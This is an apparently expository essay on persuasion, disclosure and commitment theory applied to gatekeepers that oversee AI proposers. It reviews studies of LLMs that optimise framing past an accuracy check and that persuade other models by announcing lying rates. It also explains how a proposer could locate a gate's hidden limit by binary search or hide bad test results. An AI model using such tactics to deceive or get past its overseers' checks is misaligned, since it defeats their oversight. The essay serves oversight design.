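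### Separating framing from evidence

*Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models framing and evidence together. The sender chooses a frame, such as a slogan, before learning the facts, so the frame gives a rational listener no information about them, but it may still change the listener's prior. The sender then provides evidence, and the listener updates the new prior by Bayes' rule. The effect of each frame depends on the listener's psychology and on social norms, neither of which the sender can change.

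Even a small effect on the prior can reverse a decision. Consider a judge who approves a plan only when at least 75% sure it is sound. In the stress test that 90% of sound plans and 30% of flawed ones pass, this judge needs a prior of at least 50% to approve a plan that passes. A frame that moved the prior from 49% to 50% would therefore turn rejection into approval on the same evidence. In Dütting and colleagues' version of the prosecutor's trial, raising the prior probability of guilt from 33% to one third increases the conviction rate from zero to about 66%. They prove that such jumps are almost universal when the evidence is fixed and at least one result could occur whatever the truth is.

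These jumps also make framing hard to plan, because a small mistake about how listeners will react can leave the sender with nothing. Finding the best frame for fixed evidence is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, even if the sender knows exactly what belief each frame will produce. The problem is easier for a sender that can also choose the evidence, because it can design the evidence with a margin for error so that small mistakes do little harm. If framing could produce any belief, a sender that cared only about the listener's action would need no evidence.

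Dütting and colleagues tested a practical version on clothing advertisements. They took the real slogan and product description of an outdoor brand, Patagonia, and gave the brand a fictional name. The aim was to attract shoppers who care more about style than about hiking. Their system repeated four steps:

1. A language model wrote a slogan and a description.
2. GPT-5.2 estimated how stylish and durable such shoppers would expect the clothes to be.
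3. A language model scored the text for factual accuracy.
4. An ordinary program calculated the best discount policy for those expectations, and the writing model received the resulting score.

In this set-up, discounts were the evidence, because shoppers could learn which kinds of product the brand tended to discount. Both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 improved on the original score, and Claude, which made bolder changes, did better. Neither reached the score that would be possible if framing could produce any belief.

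The researchers also asked 55 people to judge the original Patagonia text, and GPT-5.2's estimate was very close to theirs. But the researchers did not test the improved slogans on people, so the gains are a model's predictions about shoppers. The accuracy check allowed general marketing language and the omission of facts. A gatekeeper that checked an AI's explanations for false statements in this way would miss most framing.

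### Promising to lie only sometimes

A proposer can gain from choosing the evidence because it is bound to a known reporting rule. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse*, ask whether a language model can get a similar benefit by merely announcing such a rule. Their persuader tells the listener how often it would lie. For example, a car seller might say that if the car were bad, there's an 80% chance they would lie about it.

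In one scenario, Alice wants her neighbour Bob to try vertical farming, which has an 80% chance of working. Bob gains 1 if it works and loses 5 if it fails, so his expected return is −0.2 and he should refuse. Suppose Alice would always recommend the method if it were going to work, and 30% of the time if it were not. Her recommendation would then raise Bob's estimate of the chance of success to 93% and his expected return to 0.58, so he should accept.

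But nothing binds Alice to the 30%. She could announce that figure and recommend the method every time, so her announcement is itself cheap talk. He and colleagues accept that perfect credibility is impossible in a single conversation, but they rely on the idea that admitting to some dishonesty sounds more believable than claiming to be completely honest.

In a test of the approach, DeepSeek-V3.1 tried to persuade language models acting as listeners in 1,000 scenarios where both sides knew the listener's prior and payoffs. Listeners accepted 98% of the time when it announced a rule and showed the calculation, and 85% of the time when it expressed the same reasoning in everyday language. A persuader using ordinary rhetoric succeeded in 38% of cases, and a simpler one in 21%.

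He and colleagues designed the scenarios so that a listener with no further information should refuse. The argument about yes-or-no gates implies that a rational listener who treated the announcement as cheap talk would have refused every time, so the 98% result is far from what a rational judge would produce. The listeners' instructions may have contributed, because they included a worked example in which following the sender's recommendation was the best choice.

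A smaller experiment used DeepSeek-V3.2 as both proposer and listener and varied the mathematics in the proposals. Listeners who had been told about Bayesian persuasion accepted 80% of proposals with correct calculations, 56% with incorrect ones, and 75% with similar-looking calculations that had no bearing on the decision. He and colleagues conclude that the appearance of authority probably accounts for more of the effect than correct reasoning does, although they could not completely separate the two.

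When He and colleagues tripled the possible loss, listeners' acceptance of the version with explicit calculations fell from 96% to 31%. These listeners responded to the size of the risk and, to some extent, to errors in the arithmetic, but they often accepted the announced rate of lying, which they had no way to check.

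## What a gatekeeper gains by fixing its acceptance rule

Most of the gatekeepers described so far judge each proposal as it arrives and approve anything that leaves them no worse off. The proposer can therefore submit something only just good enough to be approved. A gatekeeper can often do better by committing in advance to a stricter rule, even though it will sometimes have to reject a proposal that would have left it better off. The proposer still chooses what to submit, but the rule limits how much the owner can lose from that choice.

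### A minimum standard for delegated search

*Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) works out how much an owner loses by leaving a search to a proposer with different aims. The proposer draws *n* candidates at random from a pool. Each candidate is worth *x* to the owner and *y* to the proposer, and the two values may be related in any way. The proposer submits one candidate, and the owner can measure its *x* but never sees the others. The status quo is worth zero to both sides.

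The owner approves a proposal only if *x* reaches a fixed bar, θ. Kleinberg and Kleinberg set θ so that the best of *n* candidates has an even chance of reaching it. They prove that, however hostile the proposer is, the owner then gets on average at least half of what it would get by examining all *n* candidates and taking the best.

If we ignore ties, at least one candidate reaches the bar half of the time, and whichever one the proposer picks is then worth at least θ. When a candidate beats the bar, there is at least an even chance that no other candidate does, in which case the proposer has no worse candidate that would be accepted. The owner therefore gets at least half of θ, plus at least half of the average amount by which the best candidate exceeds θ. Together these are at least half the average value of the best candidate.

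Suppose that the candidates' values to the owner are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that the proposer draws ten candidates and always prefers the one the owner likes least. An owner who could search alone would average 91. An owner who accepted any proposal would get the worst of the ten, which averages 9. If the owner accepts only candidates worth at least 93.3, half of the searches end in rejection, but the owner still averages 48.

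The right bar rises with *n*, from 50 for a single draw to 93.3 for ten draws and 99.3 for a hundred. If the owner set the bar for ten draws and the proposer made only one, 93 searches in 100 would produce nothing, and the owner would average about 6 instead of 50. If the bar stayed the same while the proposer's search grew, it would be too low. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the proposer has searched matters more than knowing how much it stands to gain, because the rule uses *n* but not *y*.

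The owner must also know roughly what the pool contains. Hajiaghayi and Shin note that with a single proposer, no rule that ignores the distribution of values can guarantee any fixed share of the ideal result. An owner may be able to count an AI's attempts if the AI runs on the owner's computers, but knowing how good the candidates are likely to be is much harder in a field that nobody has explored.

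The guarantee comes from a problem about gambling. A gambler sees *n* prizes one at a time and must take or refuse each on the spot, while a prophet who can foresee them all takes the best. Theorems called *prophet inequalities* show how close the gambler can come to the prophet. In one, a gambler who takes the first prize above a well-chosen bar averages at least half as much as the prophet. Kleinberg and Kleinberg noticed that delegated search has the same structure if the candidates are lined up in the proposer's order of preference. The proposer submits the first candidate that clears the owner's bar, which is also the one the gambler would take.

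Stronger results also carry over. If *x* and *y* are unrelated, the owner can secure about 63% (1 − 1/*e*) of the ideal by setting a suitable bar. If the owner can also see *y*, it can secure close to 74.5% when *n* is large by demanding a higher *x* from proposals that the proposer likes more.

Asking the proposer for a list of candidates instead of one would not improve these results. The owner can replace any more elaborate procedure by announcing that it will accept any outcome that procedure could lead to. The proposer will then submit the same outcome it would have steered the procedure towards.

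The bar works only if the owner keeps to it. The owner in the example has to refuse a candidate worth 80, even though it is far better than a status quo worth zero. If the proposer expected the owner to accept such a candidate anyway, it would go back to submitting the worst candidate it had.

### When checking is expensive

Kleinberg and Kleinberg assume that the owner can measure a proposal's value at no cost. In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the proposer can lie about the value, and the owner incurs a cost for each check.

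Suppose there are 100 designs, each with a 3% chance of being worth €1 million and otherwise worthless, and that a check costs €20,000. An owner who checked them one by one would make about €320,000 after costs. A proposer that knows which designs are good can save the owner most of the cost of checking. If the owner promises to check the one design the proposer submits and approve it only if it is good, the proposer has no reason to submit a bad one, and the owner makes about €930,000. But if a check cost as much as a good design was worth, the owner would do better to skip checking and pick a design blindly, for an average of €30,000.

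Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that an owner who always ignores the proposer can end up with a tiny fraction of what the best possible rule would achieve, and so can an owner who always checks a single proposal. If consulting the proposer is free, using whichever approach has the higher expected value guarantees at least a third of the best rule's result. The guarantee rises to a half if every check costs the same.

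These are shares of what the best rule could achieve with costly checks. Hajiaghayi and Shin report that when checks cost money, no rule can guarantee a fixed share of what an owner who saw everything for free would get. A rule that only permits or forbids types of action in advance, without looking at a proposal's value, can't guarantee a fixed share either.

### A stricter judge

A gatekeeper that fixes its bar in advance can get better evidence as well as better proposals. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a trial, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, but the prosecutor wins 60 convictions from a judge who convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor's highest possible conviction rate is the prior probability of guilt divided by the judge's bar. If the judge commits in advance to a bar of 90%, that rate falls to 0.3/0.9, or about 33%.

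| Judge's bar | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 75% | 40 | 10 | 90 |
| 90% | 33.3 | 3.3 | 96.7 |
| Certainty | 30 | 0 | 100 |

If the judge convicts only when certain of guilt, the prosecutor can win convictions only by completely separating the guilty from the innocent. She has the same aims and still chooses the investigation, but her best choice is now the one an honest investigator would make.

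Only a judge who cannot relent has this power. Suppose the judge announces a bar of 90%, but the prosecutor presents an investigation that puts the probability of guilt at 51%. Convicting would be right 51% of the time and acquitting only 49%, so a judge who is free to reconsider will convict. The prosecutor knows this, so the announcement changes nothing. A program can hold to a bar when a person might not, provided its owner cannot overrule it. Otherwise, the owner would be tempted to do so whenever a rejected proposal looked better than the status quo.

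*Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) summarises results by Glazer and Rubinstein, and by Sher, on persuaders who already hold certain pieces of evidence and choose what to show. In those models, the person deciding gains nothing by committing to a rule. The judge's bar, by contrast, is valuable because it changes which investigation the prosecutor orders.

### When the best evidence is imperfect

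Requiring certainty is the best rule only if the prosecutor's tests can provide it. *Screening for Choice Sets* (Gan and Li, 2026) considers a proposer whose tests have limited accuracy, where only the proposer knows the limit. Suppose the best available test is right 90% of the time for guilty and innocent defendants alike. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, 27 guilty and 7 innocent people test positive, so someone who tests positive has a 27/34, or about 79%, chance of being guilty.

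A judge with a bar of 79% would get about 90 verdicts right, but at 80% the judge would never convict and would get 70 right, the same as with no evidence. The best bar is just below the strongest evidence the prosecutor can produce, and a judge who guesses slightly too high loses all the benefit.

Asking the prosecutor what her best test is would not solve the problem. If the judge promised to convict on a positive result from that test, a prosecutor with a perfect test would get 30 convictions if she disclosed it and 34 if she claimed that 90% accuracy was the best she could do. More accurate tests produce fewer convictions here because most defendants are innocent, so a more capable prosecutor has more reason to hide what she can do.

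Gan and Li's solution is a quota with a minimum standard. The judge announces, for example, that 34 defendants in 100 will be convicted, starting with those facing the strongest evidence, but nobody who is less than 50% likely to be guilty. With the 90% test, the judge convicts the 34 who test positive and gets 90 verdicts right. With a perfect test, the judge convicts all 30 guilty people, wrongly convicts 4 innocent ones, and gets 96 verdicts right. The prosecutor gets 34 convictions in both cases, so she has nothing to gain by hiding the better test.

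A prosecutor who cared only about the number of convictions would have no reason to reveal the better test either. Bergemann, Gan and Li (2023), in *Managing Persuasion Robustly*, assume that the proposer puts some weight on the right decision, but may also have a preference of any strength about how often each decision is made. A quota fixes those frequencies, so that preference no longer affects the choice of evidence. The proposer is left with only the interest it shares with the gatekeeper, so it picks the evidence most useful to the gatekeeper. One of the paper's examples of such a proposer is a generative AI whose training rewarded its style of output.

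Bergemann and colleagues compare the quota with a harsher rule, under which the gatekeeper demands one particular test and punishes the proposer for bringing any other. The two work equally well if the gatekeeper knows exactly which tests are possible and what the proposer dislikes. But if the demanded test doesn't exist, the gatekeeper punishes every proposer and wastes whatever evidence they bring. Bergemann and colleagues prove that a quota minimizes the worst possible shortfall when the gatekeeper knows neither the proposer's bias nor its tests. Under a quota, though, the gatekeeper must approve the same share of proposals even when the evidence would justify a different one.

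The result also depends on what kind of bias the proposer has. If the proposer's preference about decisions may vary with the facts, the best quota is the one the gatekeeper would choose using only the weakest evidence it can count on. For a judge who can count on no evidence, that means convicting nobody.

### Approval when research costs money

Unlike the prosecutor, whose investigations were free, a drug company pays for its trials, so a stricter standard may lead it to give up. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, model a company that always wants approval and a regulator that wants to approve only good products. The company pays for research by the day. Both sides see the results as they arrive and update the probability that the product is good. The company stops when that probability reaches the regulator's standard or falls so low that more research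 is no longer worth the money.

The table below applies their model to invented figures. As before, 30 products in 100 are good, the regulator minds both kinds of error equally, and there is no penalty for delay. Research is cheap enough that a company facing a 90% bar spends, on average, about 14% of what approval is worth to it.

| Regulator's bar | Company gives up at | Products approved | Good products lost | Correct decisions |
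|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4% | 56 | 2 | 70 |
| 90% | 11% | 24 | 8 | 89 |
| 99% | 17% | 16 | 14 | 86 |
| 99.9% | 25% | 7 | 23 | 77 |

A higher bar makes research less likely to pay off, so the company abandons products that still have a fair chance of being good. In this example, the best bar is about 90%. At 99.99%, the company would do no research. If research were free, the company would never give up early, and the best bar would again be certainty.

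The regulator needs to bind itself for a different reason from the judge. Henry and Ottaviani first consider a company that can ask for approval only once. The company stops its research as soon as the regulator is barely willing to approve, as in the table's first row. As the costs of research and delay fall to zero, the result approaches the one in Kamenica and Gentzkow's trial.

Suppose instead that the regulator can refuse for now and wait for more research. The regulator benefits from every extra study, but the company pays for it. If delay doesn't harm the regulator, it will always want one more study, and a company that foresees this won't begin. If delay harms both sides, the regulator will eventually approve, but its standard is still so high that the company gives up too soon. A regulator that can fix its standard in advance chooses a lower one, and both sides do better. Unlike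 the judge, who gains from being unable to relax the standard, the regulator gains from being unable to raise it.

*Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) points out that the result without commitment assumes the company cannot pause its experiments without abandoning the product. If it could, many outcomes would be possible, depending on what each side expected of the other.

Henry and Ottaviani relate their model to the history of drug regulation in the United States. In 1938, after a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed 106 people, Congress first required companies to submit safety data. The Food and Drug Administration gradually gained the power to ask for more evidence. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress passed amendments that let the agency set standards for each stage of testing before the research began.

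A gatekeeper can fix its acceptance rule in advance and still let the bar change. Henry and Ottaviani describe a result by McClellan in which the regulator does best by starting with a strict bar and lowering it by a set rule if the evidence turns bad enough that the company would otherwise quit. The regulator never lowers the bar below the point where it would be indifferent between approving and rejecting.

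Henry and Ottaviani also find that if research is expensive enough, the combined payoff to the company and the regulator is highest when the company can make its single request and the regulator cannot insist on more research. Part of the reason is that this total includes the company's gain from approval, which the regulator ignores. That reason applies less well to an AI, because its owner would probably give no weight to any gain the AI gets from approval. But a strict bar can still lose good proposals, so it is most attractive where an AI can easily produce decisive evidence, as with a formal proof, and less so where the AI needs a long trial in the physical world.

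### Whether the proposer should know the rule

An acceptance threshold can improve the evidence only if it is public. If the judge secretly required a 90% probability of guilt and the prosecutor expected 50%, she would bring evidence just strong enough for 50%, and the judge would acquit every defendant.

A gatekeeper that has no fixed acceptance rule and compares each proposal with the status quo can benefit from keeping its preferences secret. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the agenda setter knows exactly what the voters want and proposes the option it likes best among those they will accept. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2021) ask what a proposer should do if it does not know the gatekeeper's ideal outcome. It can offer a menu and let the gatekeeper choose one item or reject them all.

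Suppose the status quo is 0, the proposer's ideal is 1, and the gatekeeper's ideal is equally likely to be anywhere in between. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the outcome and its ideal.

| Proposer's position | Best offer | Average outcome | Proposer's average loss | Gatekeeper's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the ideal | twice the ideal, up to 1 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
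| Doesn't know it, may offer one option | 2/3 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Doesn't know it, may offer a menu | everything from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 |

When the proposer offers the full menu, the gatekeeper picks its ideal policy, even though the proposer controls every option on offer. If the proposer removed the middle of the menu, some gatekeepers who wanted a moderate policy would accept a higher one, but others would choose a lower one. A proposer that dislikes risk loses more from the lower choices than it gains from the higher ones. Kartik and colleagues prove that the full menu is best for the proposer whenever higher gatekeeper ideals, within the range between the status quo and the proposer's own ideal, are no more common than lower ones.

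If high ideals are more common and the proposer's loss is proportional to distance, the proposer does best to offer only its own ideal, rather than the full menu, and risk a rejection. More generally, the proposer offers less choice when it thinks the gatekeeper is likely to agree. It then has less reason to fear a veto, so a gatekeeper with a reputation for sympathy gets a worse menu.

A proposer can also learn about the gatekeeper from a veto and use what it learns in its next proposal. A gatekeeper may therefore reject a proposal it likes in the hope of a better one. In 2016, for example, President Obama vetoed a bill but promised to sign it if Congress addressed his concerns. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) studies a proposer that can keep making offers indefinitely and cannot commit to any future offer.

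Suppose the gatekeeper is either cautious, with an ideal of 0.4, or bold, with an ideal of 0.6. The proposer thinks the gatekeeper is 90% likely to be bold and wants the outcome to be as close to 1 as possible. Both sides are patient. A cautious gatekeeper will accept anything up to 0.8, and a bold one would accept 1 if the only alternative were the status quo.

If the proposer starts by asking for 1, the bold gatekeeper has good reason to refuse, because it expects the proposer to come down to 0.8 to win over the cautious kind, and 0.8 is closer to its own ideal. The proposer therefore ends up with about 0.8 from both kinds, so the bold gatekeeper benefits from keeping its type secret.

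But the proposer can also start low, a tactic that Ali, Kartik and Kleiner call "leapfrogging". It first offers slightly less than 0.2, the point at which the bold gatekeeper would be indifferent between the offer and 1. The cautious gatekeeper accepts because it expects nothing better later. The bold one refuses. The proposer then knows it is facing the bold gatekeeper, so it asks for 1 and never lowers its demand. It gets about 0.2 one time in ten and 1 the rest of the time, an average of about 0.92.

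Ali, Kartik and Kleiner prove that, under some conditions, a patient proposer that can keep trying does almost as well as one that could commit to the best menu. But if expectations favour the gatekeeper, being able to try again can leave the proposer worse off than making a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Both outcomes can be equilibria, so the result depends partly on what each side expects.

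A mechanical gate can't use secrecy in this way. It gives the same answer to the same proposal every time, and it never refuses an acceptable proposal to get a better one. If it has a hidden limit somewhere between 0 and 1,000, a proposer can submit 500, then 250 or 750 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range until it has located the limit to within one unit, which takes ten attempts. Withholding the reasons for rejections, as the design in *The Gate Stands Outside* does, would not prevent this, because the proposer needs only a yes or a no. The owner could slow the search by limiting attempts, or by letting the first approved proposal take effect and end the process. But a proposer that can study a copy of the gate, or guess its rule from the owner's published aims, may not need to search at all. The owner should therefore choose a limit that it would be content for the proposer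 to know.

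## What rival proposers and duties to disclose can do

A proposer that chooses which evidence to submit can choose what to leave out. To get at the missing evidence, an owner can either have the gatekeeper treat silence as a bad sign or bring in a rival with a reason to reveal what the first proposer has hidden.

### When silence counts against the proposer

The classic argument about silence comes from two papers, Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981). In both, a seller can be vague or say nothing but cannot lie, because the buyer can check any claim. Grossman imagines a box that holds up to 100 apples. The buyer can infer that a seller who promises "at least six" has exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven to get a better price. By the same reasoning,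 a seller who promises nothing has an empty box.

Suppose a maintenance plan is worth 0, 12, 30 or 90 thousand euros to its owner, with equal odds. The proposer knows the actual value and can prove it. The gatekeeper grants a budget equal to the plan's expected value, and the proposer wants the largest budget possible.

| Plans whose proposers stay silent | Budget for a silent proposer | Who would do better by disclosing |
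|---|---|---|
| 0, 12, 30 and 90 | 33 | the proposer with 90 |
| 0, 12 and 30 | 14 | the proposer with 30 |
| 0 and 12 | 6 | the proposer with 12 |
| 0 | 0 | nobody |

Once the proposer with the best plan discloses, the gatekeeper thinks less of those who stay silent, so the proposer with the next best plan discloses too. Economists call this *unravelling*. It continues until only the proposer of the worthless plan, who has nothing to gain from disclosure, stays silent, and the gatekeeper can infer from silence that a plan is worthless. On these assumptions, a legal duty to disclose would add nothing to a ban on lying.

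The argument is weaker for a gatekeeper that can only approve or reject. Suppose it approves any plan with an expected value of at least 25. If every proposer stays silent, the average plan is worth 33, so the gatekeeper approves them all. Even the proposer with the best plan then has no reason to disclose its value, because it cannot get more than approval. Milgrom's buyer doesn't have this problem, because it buys more units when it thinks the product is better. A yes-or-no gatekeeper can solve the problem by committing in advance to reject silent proposers. The proposers whose plans are worth 30 and 90 will then prove it, and the owner avoids the other two plans. If the threshold were above 33, the gatekeeper would reject silent proposers even without this commitment.

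### When silence has an innocent explanation

Assuming the worst is less reasonable when the proposer may have nothing to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not affect their firm's future earnings. In *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith works through one answer for Stanford students, which is that some managers have no forecast and cannot prove it. Managers with bad forecasts can then pass for managers who have none.

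In the maintenance example, suppose that 20 proposers in 100 have no test result, and that the other 80 are spread evenly over the four values. If the proposers with 0 and 12 stay silent, 60 proposers are silent in all. The 20 without a result have plans worth 33 on average, so the average for the whole group is

(20 × 33 + 20 × 0 + 20 × 12) / 60 = 15.

A proposer whose plan is worth 12 does better by staying silent, which earns 15, than by disclosing, while one whose plan is worth 30 still discloses. Honest proposers without results lose out, since they also get 15 for plans worth 33 on average. If half of all proposers had no result, silence would earn 24. Smith shows that the cut-off for disclosure rises with the share of proposers without results but always stays below the overall average, so proposers still disclose evidence that a plan is better than average. Unravelling also stops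 early if disclosure is expensive, since a proposer would not spend 15 to prove that its plan is worth 12.

An AI's owner can reduce this problem by keeping a log of every test the AI runs, so that the AI cannot hide a bad result by claiming it has no result. The log doesn't help if the AI skips a test because it guesses the result would be bad.

Penalties for withholding information can reduce disclosure. In *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure*, Dye (2017) studies a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if caught withholding an estimate of an asset's value. The seller discloses less often when the damages are larger or the chance of being caught is higher, probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for an asset whose seller says nothing. A gatekeeper that punished withholding by rejecting the proposal would not create this effect.

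### The best results out of many

A proposer may also disclose only some of its results. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few of the seller's results. In equilibrium the seller reports the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. The buyer must know how many results there are to reason this way, but a gatekeeper often doesn't know how many tests an AI has run.

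Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) prove in *Strategic Sample Selection* that selection sometimes makes evidence more informative. They compare a few results drawn at random with the same number picked as the best from a larger set. Which is more informative depends on how luck affects the results.

Suppose flawed plans score 0 on average on a test and sound plans score 1, with normal (bell-shaped) random variation and a standard deviation of 1 for each group. The gatekeeper sees one score and wants to accept no more than 10% of flawed plans.

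| What the gatekeeper sees | Bar | Flawed plans accepted | Sound plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random score | 1.28 | 10% | 61% |
| The best of ten, with the bar adjusted | 2.31 | 10% | 37% |
| The best of ten, believing it to be one random score | 1.28 | 65% | under 1% |

A gatekeeper that knows it is seeing the best of ten scores makes fewer mistakes than it would with one score picked at random. The best score contains a lot of luck, but the amount of luck varies less than in a random score, so the gatekeeper can allow for it by requiring a higher score.

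This depends on the luck following a bell curve. If it followed an exponential distribution, in which very lucky scores are more common, selection would raise the share of sound plans rejected from 73% to 75%. In a 2018 version of the paper, Di Tillio and colleagues give the exact condition for a single reported score. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that the luck is at most *x*, selection helps when the graph of log(−log *F*) bends downwards (is concave) and hurts when it bends upwards (is convex). When the graph is a straight line, as it is for the Gumbel distribution, selection makes no difference to a gatekeeper that expects it.

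The third row of the table shows how selection can hurt a gatekeeper that doesn't know about it. But even unnoticed selection can help a gatekeeper that is strongly inclined to reject. Suppose the bar is so strict that, on one random score, only 0.1% of flawed plans pass and 98% of sound plans fail. If the proposer secretly picks the best of ten scores, 1% of flawed plans pass and 83% of sound plans fail. The gatekeeper is better off if that bar was the best one for a random score. Di Tillio and colleagues also find that uncertainty about the number of results tends to hurt the gatekeeper, although selected evidence can still be better than random evidence.

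An owner may therefore gain more from counting an AI's tests than from forbidding it to choose which ones to report. A ban can even reduce the evidence available, because a researcher who may report only randomly chosen results has less reason to collect many. In theory, selection benefits the researcher when the gatekeeper leans towards rejection and harms the researcher when it leans towards approval, but *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested this in a laboratory and found that researchers always gained. These results assume that the random error in each score is independent, so they don't carry over directly to an AI that analyses one dataset in 100 ways, because all 100 analyses share the random error in the data.

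### A second sender

In slides for a talk, Gentzkow and Kamenica mention a long legal and political tradition, including the adversarial court system, which holds that competition between persuaders produces more information. In *Competition in Persuasion* (2017), they conclude that whether it does depends on which tests each side can run.

In the trial described earlier, 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, and the prosecutor's chosen investigation leads the judge to convict 60. If a defence lawyer who wants acquittals can also order any investigation, the lawyer will order a test that identifies the 30 innocent people among those 60. Whenever the judge is unsure about a defendant, the side that would lose the verdict gains from another test. Testing therefore continues until the judge knows the truth about every defendant, and correct verdicts rise from 70 to 100.

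This works because either side can add information and neither can take away what the other has revealed. Gentzkow and Kamenica's condition is that each sender, whatever the others reveal, can produce any more informative result alone. If it holds, competing senders reveal no less than they would if they chose their evidence together, whatever their aims. Without it, competition leaves the gatekeeper with less information for some aims. For example, suppose a plan's safety becomes clear only from two files read together, and each of two proposers holds one. Both might benefit from publishing the pair, but neither gains from publishing one file alone, so both may stay silent.

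Even when the condition holds, adding senders is not enough to ensure more disclosure. Two prosecutors who both wanted convictions would be content with the investigation that leads to 60 convictions. Proposers that compete for the same approval have a stronger reason to disclose. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (2020) models similar senders who each reveal something about the quality of their own proposal, hoping the receiver will pick it. Each reveals more as the number of rivals grows, approaching full disclosure.

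### Competition between misaligned AIs

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask whether someone could get the benefits of a perfectly aligned AI by consulting several misaligned ones. In their model, a user must choose an action, and the best action depends on facts the AIs know more about than the user does. Each AI, or the company behind it, commits to a rule for how it will converse, much as a company fixes a model's weights before release. The user sees the rules, talks to the AIs and then acts. Every AI cares about what the user does. The result concerns *Nash equilibria*, in which no AI can gain by changing its rule while the others keep theirs.

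Let *v*(*a*, *y*) be the user's score for action *a* when the facts are *y*, and let *u*₁ to *u*ₖ be the AIs' scores, all between 0 and 1. The main condition is that there are weights *w*₁ to *w*ₖ, none negative and adding up to 1, and a constant *c*, such that

|*w*₁*u*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *w*ₖ*u*ₖ(*a*, *y*) + *c* − *v*(*a*, *y*)| ≤ ε

for every action and every set of facts. The set of all such weighted averages is the *convex hull* of the AIs' scores, so the condition says that the user's score lies within ε of that set, apart from a constant. No single AI has to be close to the user, and the user doesn't need to know the weights.

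One of Collina and colleagues' examples is a doctor who consults AIs made by drug companies. With two companies and invented numbers, suppose that each AI values the patient's health as the doctor does but adds 0.2 whenever the doctor prescribes its maker's drug. For a patient who would do better on Drug A, the scores are:

| Prescription | Doctor's score | AI from the maker of A | AI from the maker of B | Average of the two AIs |
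|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Drug B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The average is exactly 0.1 above the doctor's score for both drugs, and the same is true for a patient who would do better on Drug B. Adding a constant of −0.1 removes the difference, so ε is zero even though the second AI is indifferent between the right drug and the wrong one.

Under this condition, Collina and colleagues prove that in any equilibrium the user's expected score is at least

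(expected score with a perfectly aligned AI) − 2ε.

If one AI switched to the rule a perfectly aligned AI would use, the user could rely on that AI alone and do at least as well as with an aligned AI. In equilibrium, no AI would gain from this switch, so the weighted average of the AIs' present scores is at least as high as the weighted average of the scores they would each get by switching. Each average matches the user's score in that situation to within ε, apart from a constant that cancels out. The user's present score can therefore fall short of the aligned score by at most 2ε.

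The proof requires the result of a switch to be the same whichever AI makes it. Collina and colleagues give three situations in which this is at least approximately true:

- **The user talks to every AI,** and an aligned AI could tell the user exactly which action is best.
- **The user reports its beliefs honestly and sometimes picks a slightly worse action.** An aligned AI then only needs to convey roughly how good each action is, but the guarantee is a little weaker.
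- **The user tests every AI first and then relies only on the best one.** This version needs no further assumption about the facts or what an AI can convey.

The last version is probably the easiest for an owner to copy, because it resembles choosing a supplier after a trial period.

Consulting several AIs is not enough if they ignore one another. Collina and colleagues show this with another trial, in which 60 of 90 defendants are guilty and the judge's score is the sum of the prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's. If each side ignores the other when preparing evidence, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict everyone anyway, and the defence lawyer orders a test that makes half of the guilty look innocent. The judge then gets 60 verdicts right, the same number as with no evidence, whereas in equilibrium the judge would get all 90 right.

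### Tests on ethical judgements and films

Collina and colleagues tested whether a mixture of imperfect AIs can match a target better than any one of them. For ethics, the target was GPT-4.1-mini's ratings of 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset when prompted to judge them as an ordinary person with common sense. The researchers had another model reword the prompt 100 times and treated GPT-4.1-mini's answers to each version as coming from a separate AI. For films, the target was the average rating that people gave each film in the MovieLens dataset, and the AIs' ratings again came from 100 versions of a prompt.

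The researchers chose the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. With all 100 AIs, the best weighted average had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's on ETHICS, and about 71% lower on MovieLens. When the weights did not have to add up to 1, the reduction rose to about 75% on MovieLens and stayed the same on ETHICS. These mixtures gave weight to only about 18 AIs on ETHICS and 26 on MovieLens. Mixtures of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did.

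These figures support the general idea but don't measure ε. The guarantee depends on the largest error over all actions and facts, and a mixture with a small average error can still be badly wrong in a few cases. Collina and colleagues estimated ε in a separate set of small simulated games with up to six AIs. The user's score never fell below the guarantee and was often well above it. In most of the games, adding a second AI helped significantly.

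### Biases that the AIs share

The main objection is that AIs trained in similar ways may be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the doctor can also prescribe nothing. The companies compete over which drug the doctor prescribes, but both gain from prescriptions in general. Each company's AI still adds 0.2 for its own drug, so the average is 0.1 too high for either drug but correct for no drug. Adding a single constant can't make the average correct for both the drugs and no drug. The best constant, −0.05, leaves ε at 0.05, so the guarantee allows the doctor to lose up to 0.1.

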